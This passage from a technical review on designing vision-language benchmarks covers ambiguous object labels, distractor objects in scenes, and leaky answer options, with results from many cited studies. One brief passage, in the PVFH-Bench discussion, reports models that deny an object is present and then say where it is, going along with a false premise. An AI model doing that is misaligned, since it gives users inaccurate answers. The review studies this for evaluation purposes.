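With ten objects in each set, the averages are also imprecise. BLIP-2's drop is about three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing, but Qwen's is only 1.3 times its standard error (calculated here from the published standard deviations). On ROUGE, a simpler measure of shared words, four of the eight models did better on the printed objects. This may be because every recorded description of a printed object includes "plastic" and a colour, which a model can get right without knowing what the object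 is.

A better test would use printed copies of the same ten tools in their original colours. This is easy in a rendered benchmark, because the builder can keep the 3D model of a hammer and change only its surface.

The study also has an ambiguous object name. The only pan on its object lists is plastic and is described as "plastic black cast iron pan", yet the paper gives "Cast iron skillet" as an example of a successful recognition. That answer is right only if "cast iron" refers to the style of pan rather than the material.

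### How Common-O's labels affect correct answers

Common-O has the same problem on a larger scale. Ross and colleagues took the objects for its rendered scenes from the Digital Twin Catalog, and many of the answer options are the catalogue's category labels, almost unchanged. The catalogue also gives the matching name for each category in LVIS, a collection of photographs with more than 1,000 categories of object, which Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, introduced. Some of these names are quite different:

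| Option in Common-O | Matching LVIS name | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| fakefruit | fruit | A rendered banana may not look fake |
| fakefoodcan | can | It may look like an ordinary can of food |
| mallard (fake duck) | mallard | Some of the ducks are red or mint green, unlike any mallard |
| cast iron | pan | The catalogue also has a cast-iron teapot |
| airplane | airplane | It is small enough to scan, but the label doesn't say "toy" |

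The labels are inconsistent as well as odd, because the duck is labeled "fake" but the toy plane is labeled "airplane". A model that applies the same distinction to both might reasonably reject "airplane" for the toy.

"Fakefruit" is also too broad for a question about which objects two pictures share. The catalogue's fake fruit includes a banana, a star fruit and a slice of watermelon. If one picture contains the banana and the other the star fruit, a program that compares labels will record "fakefruit" as shared, although the pictures have no object in common. The options that seem to come from the photographs are often more specific, such as "gold jigger" and "silver jigger" (a jigger is a small measure for spirits). Awkward labels may partly explain why models did worse on the renders than on the photographs.

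Some categories also overlap. One item has the options fakefoodcan, vase, volleyball, spoon, kitchenware, fakefruit, shoes and "No objects are in common". The recorded answer is fakefoodcan, vase, kitchenware and fakefruit, which leaves out "spoon" even though a spoon is kitchenware. The catalogue calls some of its scans "Spoon" and others "Kitchen Spoon", so the kitchenware in this item might be a spoon. In that case, a model that found it in both pictures and chose "spoon" would be marked wrong.

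For another pair of pictures, both "bowl" and "kitchenware" are correct. A model could choose "kitchenware" because it detected the bowl, and score the point without detecting the object that label was meant for.

Under Common-O's strict scoring, a single misunderstood name can make a model fail an item. A hypothetical model that sees everything perfectly, but interprets each of seven names as the builders intended only 95% of the time, independently, would get about 70% of the items right (0.95⁷, own calculation). Names as unclear as "kitchenware" would lower this further. They may also explain some of the disagreement among Common-O's checkers.

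### Is a fake duck a duck?

Linguists have studied what "fake" does to the noun that follows it. Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, reviews the standard classification of adjectives, which Partee and Hans Kamp had set out in *Prototype theory and compositionality* (1995). Some adjectives pick out a part of what the noun covers. For example, skilful surgeons are a subset of surgeons. In this classification, "fake" is instead a privative adjective, which means that nothing can be both a fake gun and a gun:

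fake guns ∩ guns = ∅

By this rule, the answer to "How many guns are in the picture?" is zero if the only one is fake. But people also ask "Is that gun real or fake?", which would be odd if "gun" excluded fakes. Partee therefore changed the analysis so that listeners who hear "fake gun" stretch the meaning of "gun" to include imitations, and "fake" then picks out the imitations. Kamp and Partee had already noticed a similar case in "stone lion", where the noun seems to change its meaning because no living lion is made of stone.

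Guerrini's *Keeping Fake Simple* (2024) defends a version of the older view that a fake duck is something that is meant to resemble a duck but isn't one. By this definition, a picture of a fake duck contains no ducks. Gupta and colleagues count a toy deer as both a toy and a deer, and by the same logic a toy duck is a duck. A benchmark builder could record opposite answers for the same picture, depending on which view they follow.

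Whether people count a fake object as the real thing depends on the noun, so asking them doesn't produce a general rule either. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) compared language models with people's ratings of 798 adjective-noun combinations. People usually accept a fake watch as a watch, but they never accepted a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill. A fake crowd of paid actors may count as a crowd, but one made of painted dummies is less likely to.

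A little context settles most such cases. For 28 of the combinations, people first read a story of about 50 words. Each combination had two stories, one written to make the thing count and one to make it not count, and the ratings shifted accordingly. The best language models, such as Llama 3 70B, followed the stories about as well as people did. This is a good reason to put the naming rule in the question, since both people and models are likely to follow it.

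### How many ducks?

In an invented example, a picture shows a wooden duck decoy, a rubber duck, and a mug with a duck printed on it. The question is "How many ducks are in the picture?"

| What counts as a duck | Decoy | Rubber duck | Duck on the mug | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living ducks | no | no | no | 0 |
| Toy ducks | no | yes | no | 1 |
| Solid objects in the shape of a duck | yes | yes | no | 2 |
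| Anything that depicts a duck | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

If the options are 0, 1, 2 and 3, each is correct under some rule for what the word includes. Suppose the builder records 2 as the correct answer, but only eleven of 20 people answer 2, while six answer 3, two answer 1 and one answers 0. A model that understood the word exactly as people do would score about 55%, and its errors would look like counting errors.

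A better question is "How many duck-shaped objects are in the picture? Count toys and models, but not pictures of ducks on other objects." The answer is now 2, and the mug is a fair distractor, because a model that counts it has either failed to follow the instruction or mistaken a print for a solid object. The same instruction should accompany every counting question in the benchmark. If it appears only when the scene contains a toy or a print, a model can use the wording to predict what is in the scene.

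### Fixing the names before making the pictures

The builder should first define each category in writing, including whether toys, statues, pictures and parts of objects count. Unusual objects can reveal gaps in a definition. For example, the Digital Twin Catalog has a dragon-shaped teapot, so the builder has to define "dragon" in a way that clearly includes or excludes it.

Next, the builder runs a naming study, showing people each object as it will appear in the benchmark, without a label, and asking what they would call it. Gupta and colleagues kept a name only if two people had chosen it independently, then had five others check it against a definition. The first check alone would let many doubtful names through. If only 60% of people would call something a decoy, two people would both do so 36% of the time (own calculation).

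Asking 20 people to name each object gives a better estimate of how widely a name is used than asking only a few. If 18 of them use the same name, the share of all people who would use it is probably between 70% and 97% (95% confidence interval, own calculation). The builder can drop objects that people disagree about or give them a more specific name. If most people say "rubber duck", the label should be "rubber duck", even if the object's file is called "mallard".

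The study also produces a list of synonyms. Gupta and colleagues let people type any synonym, and their software assigned it to a single category, so "backpack" and "rucksack" counted as the same thing. Benchmarks that let a model answer in its own words need such a list. Even a multiple-choice test may need one if the model writes out names instead of letters, as GPT-4o did on Common-O. A scoring program that requires an exact match could mark "fake food can" wrong because the recorded answer is "fakefoodcan".

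A word with several meanings needs a short note to show which one is intended, as in "date_(fruit)" and "triangle_(musical_instrument)" from the dataset in *Towards Open-Vocabulary Video Instance Segmentation* (2023). In the label "mallard (fake duck)", the note contradicts the name rather than showing which meaning is intended, so a plainer name would work better.

The last step is to look for overlapping categories. COCO has few enough categories to avoid them, but Gupta and colleagues found that overlaps are inevitable with many more categories. A model should therefore label a canoe as both "canoe" and "boat", since either can be correct. In a multiple-choice benchmark, it is simpler to keep overlapping names out of the same list.

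The builder checks whether any two names could apply to the same object. If every one of Common-O's 129 objects had its own name, there would be 8,256 pairs to check (own calculation). A language model could check them first and leave the doubtful pairs to people. The item generator can then store the overlapping pairs, such as "spoon" and "kitchenware", and reject any answer list that contains both names in a pair.

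## Adding distractor objects to the scene

Once the objects have clear names, the builder can add distractor objects to each picture. These test whether a model that recognises a red mug on an empty table can still recognise it with other things in view.

Distractor objects can cause mistakes in three ways. A model may do worse because there are more objects in the scene. It may confuse the target with a similar object, such as a red mug with a red bowl. Or it may report an object that isn't there because related objects are, such as a mug when the scene contains a saucer and a teaspoon. An ordinary cluttered scene can cause mistakes in all three ways, so we can't tell from a low score on such scenes which one was responsible.

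### Tools from visual-search psychology

Psychologists have studied the effect of distractors for decades by asking people to find a target among other items on a screen. *A feature-integration theory of attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) distinguished two kinds of search. In the first, the target differs from everything else in a single feature, like a red T among black Ts. People find it about equally fast however many black Ts there are, an effect known as pop-out. In the second, only a combination of features identifies the target, like a red T among black Ts and red Ls, and each added letter slows people down.

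The slope is the extra time per added item. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) calculated it from an earlier set of human experiments. In the combination search, people took about 9 milliseconds longer per added item when the target was present and 26 when it was absent, probably because they can stop as soon as they find a target but have to keep checking if there is none. The slope separates the effect of adding items from anything that makes every display harder, such as an unfamiliar target, which would raise the whole line without necessarily making it steeper.

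In *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, Duncan and Humphreys (1989) argued that no sharp line separates easy searches from hard ones. They argued that a search gets harder as the distractors look more like the target and less like each other. A benchmark builder who replaces ten identical bowls with ten different objects may therefore make the task harder, even though the number of objects stays the same.

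### What models do on these displays

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on both kinds of search. The models had to say whether a picture contained a green circle among red circles, or a green L among red Ls and green Ts. Each picture had between 4 and 50 distractors, and half the pictures contained the target.

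The models made no mistakes with the circles, however many there were. With the letters, they were right about 90% of the time when there were five objects and much less often when there were more. Rendered 3D solids gave the same pattern. Both searches used the same range of object counts, so the number of objects alone can't explain the difference.

*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) asked models which quarter of the picture contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the target was a digit of a different colour from the distractors, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, and its accuracy stayed the same with up to 99 distractors. When the target was a 2 among 5s of the same colour, or a 5 among 2s, its accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew.

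They also varied similarity in small steps by asking for the one circle that was larger than the rest. GPT-4o found it 83% of the time when it was much larger, 72% when the difference was moderate, and 43% when it was slight. Adding circles had no significant effect when the difference was large, a small effect when it was moderate, and a larger effect when it was slight. This fits Duncan and Humphreys' argument that search gets gradually harder as similarity increases.

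A flat line is a sign of pop-out only if accuracy is high. In another of these experiments, models looked for a shaded ball lit from the opposite direction to the others. The number of balls made little difference to accuracy, but GPT-4o was right only 52% of the time, so it was having trouble even when there were few balls.

These displays have become easy for stronger models. Wick tested six model set-ups on the search for a red T among black Ts and red Ls. With 32 letters, they gave the right answer this often:

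| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

All six were perfect when the distractors were only black Ts. Each figure in the table comes from 50 displays, so the difference between 90% and 98% could be chance, but the difference between 50% and 98% could not.

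Half the displays had no target, and the models almost never reported one that wasn't there, so GPT-4o's 50% accuracy means it missed nearly every red T. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that weaker models often answer "false" by default, which inflates their accuracy on displays without a target. Builders should report miss rates and false-alarm rates separately.

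Accuracy close to 100% doesn't show which displays are harder, so Wick also counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates before its answer. In the combination search, GPT-5.5 used about five more tokens for each added letter when a red T was present, compared with almost no increase in the single-feature search. When it searched for a black T among black Ls and there was no T, it used about 80 tokens for four letters and 422 for 32.

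Claude Opus 4.8 used three or four tokens on each of these black-letter displays and got them all right. Token counts can therefore help compare displays for a single model, but they are a poor way to compare different models.

### Separating crowding from confusion

In an invented example, a model is asked "Is there a red mug in the picture?" about scenes with either 4 or 16 distractors. The dissimilar distractors are green sponges and yellow candles, which are neither red nor mugs. The similar ones are red bowls and blue mugs, which each share one feature with the target. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) uses much the same contrast in a search task, where some distractors share nothing with the target and others share one feature.

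Half the pictures of each type contain the red mug. Two invented models have these accuracies:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 dissimilar distractors | 96% | 96% |
| 16 dissimilar distractors | 94% | 76% |
| 4 similar distractors | 92% | 92% |
| 16 similar distractors | 72% | 72% |

Both models score 24 points lower on the hardest type of picture than on the easiest, so a benchmark with only those two types would miss that the causes are different. The other two types reveal this. Model A performs well with 16 objects as long as they don't resemble the mug, so its main problem is mistaking similar objects for the mug, and adding more of them gives it more chances to do so. Model B loses 20 points when the number of objects increases, whether or not they resemble the mug, so its main problem is crowding.

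To measure this, the builder can subtract the effect of adding dissimilar objects from the effect of adding similar ones. The result is (92 − 72) − (96 − 94) = 18 points for Model A and (92 − 72) − (96 − 76) = 0 for Model B.

The comparison needs many pictures because it combines the random error of four scores. With 200 pictures of each type, Model A's 18 points would have a margin of error of about ±8 points. With 25 of each type, the margin would be about ±24 points, too wide for the result to be useful (own calculation, 95% confidence intervals).

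To test whether related objects lead a model to report a mug that isn't there, the builder uses pictures without a mug. Some of the unrelated objects, such as sponges and candles, are replaced with the same number of things that usually go with a mug, such as a teaspoon, a saucer and a bag of coffee. If wrong "yes" answers rise from 3% to 15%, say, the association with mugs is probably the cause. A coffee pot would be a bad choice because its handle also makes it look like a mug, so errors could come from the resemblance instead.

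Which scenes confuse a model also depends on the task. Campbell and colleagues asked models to describe scenes of 10 to 15 coloured shapes. The researchers counted the groups of three objects in which one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixes up the features in this group may report a yellow X. The models made the most errors in scenes with the most of these groups. When the models only had to count objects, they did best if every object had a different colour and shape, and worst if all the objects were identical.

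### Objects that suggest something absent

ORIC, by Li and colleagues, tests whether a scene's context misleads a model, without adding anything to the pictures. The full benchmark has 2,000 questions about 1,000 COCO photographs. For half the questions, GPT-4o was given a list of the larger objects in a photograph and identified smaller objects in it as unlikely to appear there. For the other half, CLIP selected absent objects that would suit the scene.

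Li and colleagues then measured accuracy separately for present and absent objects. When they chose objects at random, GPT-4o recognised 86% of those present and correctly rejected 86% of those absent. When the present objects were unexpected in the scene and the absent ones suited it, those figures fell to 80% and 72%. Four of the five systems in this comparison lost more accuracy on the absent objects than on the unexpected ones. For Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, which locates named objects in images, correct rejections fell from 86% to 53%.

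The unexpected objects might have been harder to see, as with the vehicle at the edge of the ball game. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing objects of similar size in ORIC and POPE. The share of objects the models found was, on average, 13.5 percentage points lower in ORIC. Even among large objects, GPT-4o found 95% in POPE and 87% in ORIC. Size therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, although the unexpected objects may still have been partly hidden or out of focus more often.

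*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Distract-Bench, which uses edited images from existing test questions about charts, mathematical figures, everyday scenes and other subjects. GPT-Image-2 inserted something into each image that was true and plausible but irrelevant to the question. People then checked every edited image against these requirements and kept 506. Because the correct answer stays the same, each original image serves as the control for its edited version.

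GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 81.6% on the original images to 78.1% on the edited ones, or about 18 fewer correct answers (own calculation). GPT-4o dropped from 76.7% to 69.2%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 80.0% to 73.7%. Five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training in reasoning lost between 8 and 13 points, more than Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself.

GPT-5 mentioned the added material in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its right ones, which suggests that the additions caused many of the errors. But an image-generation model may also slightly change other parts of a picture when editing it. A stricter control would be a second edit that adds something of the same size but unrelated to the subject, such as a flower pot next to a chart.

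### Benchmarks in which several things change at once

*Auto-Comp*, by Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026), includes a Confusion Benchmark that repeats objects and colours in the captions, not in the pictures, to confuse models. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the easier Swap Benchmark has a model choose between the correct caption and one with the colours exchanged. In the Confusion Benchmark, the model chooses from 16 captions, including "a red cube and a red sphere".

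SigLIP 2 Giant, which matches pictures with texts as CLIP does, scored 74% on the Swap captions and 54% on the Confusion captions for plain pictures of two objects. Random guessing would score 50% on Swap and 6% on Confusion. The usual correction for guessing, which assumes that all errors come from random guesses, changes the model's scores to 48% and 51%, so the drop disappears. For InternVL3-14B, which answers in text, scores of 90% and 75% become 81% and 73% (own calculation). The repeated words may have lowered this model's accuracy, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

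By the paper's formula, the 15 wrong captions would also include "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is true. People picked the recorded caption 97.5% of the time, so the actual test probably left such captions out.

Auto-Comp does test clutter elsewhere, by comparing objects on a white background with the same kinds of object in a full scene. In the full scenes, SigLIP 2 Giant lost 3 points on the Swap captions about colour but gained 14 on those about position. However, a language model had also rewritten the captions for these scenes, making them longer and more natural. Showing each picture with both styles of caption would separate the effect of the scene from that of the wording.

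In the benchmark MIMIC, the distractors are entire photographs. In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) asked models to count objects of a given kind across several COCO photographs, some of which contained none. When the objects were all in one photograph, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 79% with one distractor to 66.5% with 34. When they were in two photographs, it fell from 75% to 12.5%.

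Each photograph also makes the model's input longer, and the added length mattered more than the number of photographs. Das and colleagues shortened the input by averaging neighbouring parts of the model's internal representation of the images. Accuracy improved a good deal, even when they cut the representation to a quarter or an eighth of its original length. Removing detail from the photographs without shortening the input didn't have the same benefit.

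They also asked models to count several kinds of object at once, which lowered accuracy sharply. This adds targets, so it shows how well a model keeps track of several things rather than how well it ignores distractors.

Each Common-O item has two pictures, and Ross and colleagues examined whether accuracy varied with how similar the objects shared by both pictures were to each other. They measured similarity with NV-Embed, a model that scores how close texts are in meaning, and used the most similar pair of shared objects in each item. Accuracy tended to be lower when this pair was more similar. The correlations for the 12 models they list range from −0.10 to −0.41, and nine are −0.30 or stronger.

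The negative correlation between similarity and accuracy doesn't prove that similar objects confuse models, because the number of shared objects could produce it even if similarity had no effect. An item with two shared objects has one pair to compare, while an item with five has ten, so the most similar pair in the larger item will usually be more alike. An item with more shared objects is also harder to get entirely right.

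The shared objects are also the targets, so we can learn little about distractors from the correlation. To test similarity among targets, the builder could keep their number fixed and change only one of them, pairing a gold jigger with a silver jigger in one version and with a candle in the other. To test distractors, the builder could put the gold jigger in both pictures and add either the silver jigger or the candle to only one picture.

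### Keeping the rest of the test the same

**Size and visibility.** Added objects can make the target smaller or hide it. If the camera moves back to fit four times as many objects at the same spacing, the target covers only a quarter as many pixels (own calculation). The builder can avoid both problems by keeping the camera fixed, leaving some places empty in scenes with few objects, and adding objects only where they don't cover the target.

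Blurring the images helps check whether small details cause a model's errors. Wick blurred the displays of 16 and 32 letters, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still found the red T when each letter was a smear a few pixels wide. If a little blur sharply lowers a model's accuracy, some of its errors on crowded scenes may be due to the small size of the objects.

Adding distractors can change how often each answer is correct. Suppose a generator picks each object at random from 20 equally likely kinds, including mugs, and the model is asked whether the scene contains a mug. A scene with four objects contains one 19% of the time, and a scene with 16 contains one 56% of the time (own calculation). A model that answers "yes" whenever a picture looks full would do better than chance without finding any mugs. Campbell and colleagues avoided this by including the target in half of the displays, as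 did Wick.

Counting questions need the same care, because a scene with more objects usually contains more of the ones being counted. Wick used one to four Ts in displays of 8, 16 and 32 letters, so the number of letters did not predict the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 counted the Ts correctly in 97% of these displays and GPT-5.5 in 99%.

**Ambiguity.** A distractor can also make a question unclear. If there is a maroon mug next to the sponges, people are unsure whether the picture contains a red mug. Too few distractors can also make a question unclear. In the experiment with shaded balls, Burden and colleagues asked for the odd one out in scenes with as few as two balls, where either could be the answer, so they compared the models with people only on scenes with at least three.

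## Choosing the wrong options in the answer list

Once the picture is finished, the builder has to choose the wrong options for the answer list. A careless choice can reveal the answer. If the options for a counting question are always the true number, one less and one more, a model can score 100% by picking the middle number every time, without counting anything.

An options-only check tests for such leaks by giving a model the answer list without the image or the question. If the list has no leaks, the model should score no better than chance.

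### How RAVEN's wrong options pointed to the right one

RAVEN, which Zhang, Gao and colleagues published in 2019, is a set of computer-drawn puzzles modelled on an intelligence test for people. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing. The shapes in the panels follow rules, such as growing larger from left to right, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options.

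The item generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right one, such as its shape, size or colour. This is useful because a solver who ignores an attribute can't rule out the options that differ only in that attribute. But it also means the right option has the most in common with the others.

In this invented example, the right answer is a large black triangle. Each wrong option in the first list differs from it in one attribute, and the second list contains every combination of two shapes, two sizes and two colours.

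| One change at a time | Every combination |
|---|---|
| large black triangle | large black triangle |
| large black square | large black square |
| large black circle | large white triangle |
| large black pentagon | large white square |
| medium black triangle | small black triangle |
| small black triangle | small black square |
| large grey triangle | small white triangle |
| large white triangle | small white square |

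In the first list, five of the eight options are triangles, six are large and six are black. A model that chooses the most common value of each attribute gets the large black triangle without seeing the puzzle. In the second list, every value appears four times, so counting doesn't help.

In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained networks on RAVEN's answer lists alone. One network, CoPINet, chose the right option about 94% of the time, compared with about 91% when it had the whole puzzle and 12.5% for guessing.

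They then built I-RAVEN, which has new answer lists like the second one above. The program copies the right answer and changes one attribute in the copy. It then copies both options and changes a second attribute in the copies, which gives four options, and does the same with a third attribute to get eight. CoPINet scored about 14% when given only these options, and about 46%, half its old score, when also given the puzzle.

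The new wrong options are probably not harder in themselves. In the example, they differ from the right answer in 1.7 attributes on average, compared with one in the first list (own calculation). This makes guessing easier, since a solver who works out only the shape and size now has two options to choose from instead of three.

### Captions that no person would write

The wording of captions can also reveal the right answer. In several tests of whether models understand how objects relate, the model sees a photograph and chooses between a true caption and a false one. Older tests made the false captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. This produced sentences such as "The grass is eating the horse," which a model could reject without using the photograph.

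*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models on the captions alone, without the photographs. One, Vera, rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other checks grammar. Picking the caption with the higher rating beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten existing tasks.

For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write false captions that were fluent and made sense. People removed any that were true of the photograph, such as one that replaced "child" with "girl" when the child was a girl. The researchers then compared the ratings of the two captions in each item and dropped items until the true and false captions each got the higher rating about equally often and by similar margins. This left 7,512 items, on which both text-only models scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

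SugarCrepe also showed that models can learn to exploit leaks. Compared with ordinary training, training CLIP with false captions in which a word had been replaced raised its accuracy from 77% to 95% on old-style captions of that kind, but only from 85% to 88% on SugarCrepe's. Most of the apparent improvement had come from learning to recognise the old false captions.

However, the text-only models were guaranteed to score 50%, because Hsieh and colleagues had used those models' ratings to select the items. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) tested SugarCrepe with other models. A captioning model that was given only the two captions averaged 79% over the benchmark's seven types of change. After further training on COCO captions, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions, it averaged 82.4%. CLIP, which was given the photographs as well as the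 captions, averaged 72.9%.

The worst leak was caption length. In over a third of the items (own calculation), ChatGPT had made the false caption by adding something to the true one, so "a teddy bear and a stuffed fish" became "a teddy bear and a stuffed fish and a robot toy". Each extra word lowers the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence, so choosing the more probable caption gave the right answer for 92% to 94% of these items. The leak was smaller where ChatGPT had replaced one object with another. Even the captioning model trained on COCO got only 72% of those items right, while CLIP got 91%.

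Filtering captions with one model also did little to stop other models from picking the true caption without the picture. On captions with added objects, the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used scored 46%, but two closely related models scored 89% and 97%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and having models match several captions with several images. VisMin does this with pairs of pictures. Each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so a model that prefers one caption regardless of the picture can't get both right.

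### Choosing objects that are absent

A yes-or-no question about an object has no list of names, but the builder still has to choose which absent objects to ask about. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of choosing them for POPE. The random version picks absent objects at random. The popular version picks the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection. The adversarial version picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a keyboard when the photograph shows a computer mouse.

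InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, answered 89% of the questions correctly in the random version, 81% in the popular one and 74% in the adversarial one. LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of the questions, so the choice of objects hardly affected its score, which was between 51% and 54% on all three versions.

The popular version also leaks answers, because its absent objects are always among the few most common ones. The answer to a question about a rare object, such as a toaster, is therefore always yes. A builder can prevent this by asking about each object equally often when it is present and when it is absent.

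The adversarial version can also end up the same as the popular one if all the scenes are alike. *3D-GRAND* (2024) applies POPE's method to indoor 3D scenes, which tend to contain similar objects. It therefore picks, for each object present, another object that often appears with it.

POPE's three versions use statistics about the whole collection and ignore what each photograph looks like. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, instead used CLIP to find the absent objects that best matched each photograph. They asked about six present and six absent objects per photograph. InternVL3 8B wrongly answered yes for about 16% of the absent objects when these were objects that often appear with the ones present, and for 24% when they were selected with CLIP (own calculation from the published precision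 and recall).

Combining three ways of choosing objects lowered this model's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, from between 77% and 84% to 61%. The main cause is probably that the combined test asked about more absent objects, rather than that it was much harder. The results imply 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4 wrong yes answers per photograph in the three separate tests and 3.1 in the combined test, slightly less than the sum of the other three (own calculation). A builder can avoid this confusion by reporting how often a model answers yes when asked about an absent object.

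Xie and colleagues also asked about real objects with false descriptions, such as a red car when the car in the picture is another colour. Precision was 9 to 24 points lower than on POPE's adversarial version. But recall, the share of present objects found, was almost identical on the two tests for all six models, which suggests that the questions about present objects used plain names, as in POPE. If so, the answer to every question with a description is no. The models evidently didn't exploit this pattern, but a model trained on such questions could. Making half the descriptions true would remove it.

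Searching for the most misleading absent object is also risky because the object with the highest CLIP score may be in the photograph but missed by the people who labelled it. A scene record avoids this problem because it lists every object in the scene.

### Confusable objects and expected answers

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses absent objects that look like something in the photograph. For each of 258 COCO photographs, a vision-language model proposed a pair of objects, such as a newspaper that was present and a magazine that was not. People checked a sample and found that 113 of 114 "absent" labels were right.

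Each photograph comes with four questions. Ten models, without extended reasoning, had these average accuracies (own calculation):

| Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is there a newspaper? | 97.2% |
| Is there a magazine? | 76.0% |
| Where is the (unrelated absent object)? | 71.9% |
| Where is the magazine? | 45.2% |

The last two questions wrongly assume that the object exists, and the right response is to point out that it doesn't. Many models that had correctly denied seeing a magazine went on to say which half of the picture it was in. Extended reasoning lowered average accuracy on the last question from 61% to 40% for the five models tested with and without it.

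These questions measure both object recognition and willingness to contradict the user. In one case, a model wrote in its reasoning that the picture had no license plate, then answered that the plate was to the right of the street sign. A builder who wants to test only vision should ask directly whether the object is there. It would also help to ask this about the unrelated object. PVFH-Bench doesn't, so we can't tell how much of the 21-point drop from the newspaper question to the magazine question comes from the resemblance between the two objects.

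*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses what people would normally expect as the tempting wrong option. The benchmark has 300 pairs of generated pictures, each with one strange picture and one ordinary one. In one pair, the chicken has six wings in the strange picture and two in the ordinary one. The question is how many wings the chicken has, and the options for both pictures are 4, 6, 2 and 8, in that order. The tempting answer, 2, is therefore wrong for the strange picture but right for the ordinary one.

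With four answer options, GPT-5.4 got 95% of the ordinary pictures right and 59% of the strange ones. It chose the expected answer in 73% of its errors on the strange pictures, compared with about 33% if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

CDH-Bench also has a yes-or-no version, with questions such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" Eight models averaged 75.2% on the strange pictures in this version and 66.9% with four options. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the expected answer in the list makes models more likely to fall back on it. But random guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and only 25% with four options. The usual correction for guessing reverses the order, giving 50% for yes-or-no and 56% for four options (own calculation). That correction assumes wrong answers are random guesses, which they clearly aren't here, so neither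 comparison shows whether listing the expected answer causes more errors.

In the published examples of the yes-or-no questions, the right answer is yes for the ordinary picture and no for the strange one, so a model that tends to answer yes will seem biased toward what is normal. Reversing half the questions, as in "Does the chicken have 6 wings and not 2?", would separate the two biases.

### Option lists and free answers

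A benchmark can also leave out the options and let the model answer in its own words. The model then can't pick the right option by luck or from clues in the list, but its answers are harder to grade.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared two answer formats on ImageNet. GPT-4o got 75% right when it had to choose from all 1,000 category names, and 71% when it answered freely and a program matched its answer to the category closest in meaning.

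With four options, GPT-4o's score depended on how the wrong ones were chosen. The supplement to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* reports a score of 99.6% with random wrong options, 95.9% with names similar to the right answer, and 90.7% with categories that another vision model often confuses with the right one. Similar names don't always mean similar objects. For "lens cap", the nearest names included "swimming cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to rule out.

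Options that are easy to rule out can also hide ImageNet's wrong labels, which affected about 14% of the images that Kisel and colleagues relabelled (own calculation). A model that scores 99.6% has probably picked many of those wrong labels because the other three options fit the images even less well.

When LLaVA-OneVision had to choose from the 1,000 names, it often wrote one that wasn't on the list. The same answers scored 43% when off-list names counted as errors and 53% when they were matched to the nearest listed name. Free answers matched in the same way scored 62%.

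Language models used as graders also disagree. In PVFH-Bench, Seed-2.0-Lite scored 69% on the "Where is the magazine?" questions with one grader and 54% with another. Wang and colleagues found that Seed-2.0-Lite often denied the object was there and then gave a position anyway, and the second grader accepted such answers less often.

POPE uses yes-or-no questions partly to avoid such problems. As evidence that these questions are more stable, Li and colleagues report that LLaVA's F1 score stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 when they reworded the question in four ways. But a model that always says yes scores 66.7 on POPE, and LLaVA nearly always said yes, so its steady score isn't good evidence that the test is stable.

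Models may favour a position in the list, so builders usually shuffle the options. In a small benchmark, shuffling can still put the right answer in some positions more often than others. In *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026), a text benchmark with 77 four-option items, the right answer was A 13 times and B 24 times after shuffling. Always answering B would score 31% (own calculation). A program can easily spread the right answers evenly across the positions instead.

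For composed scenes, a list of answer options is usually better for finding out which mistake a model makes, as in CDH-Bench. Free answers are better for finding out whether a model would notice an object without being prompted. Running a sample of items in both formats shows how much the list helps the model.

### What an options-only check can and can't tell

In options-only checks, models often do better than a trivial baseline without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the options from three text benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points.

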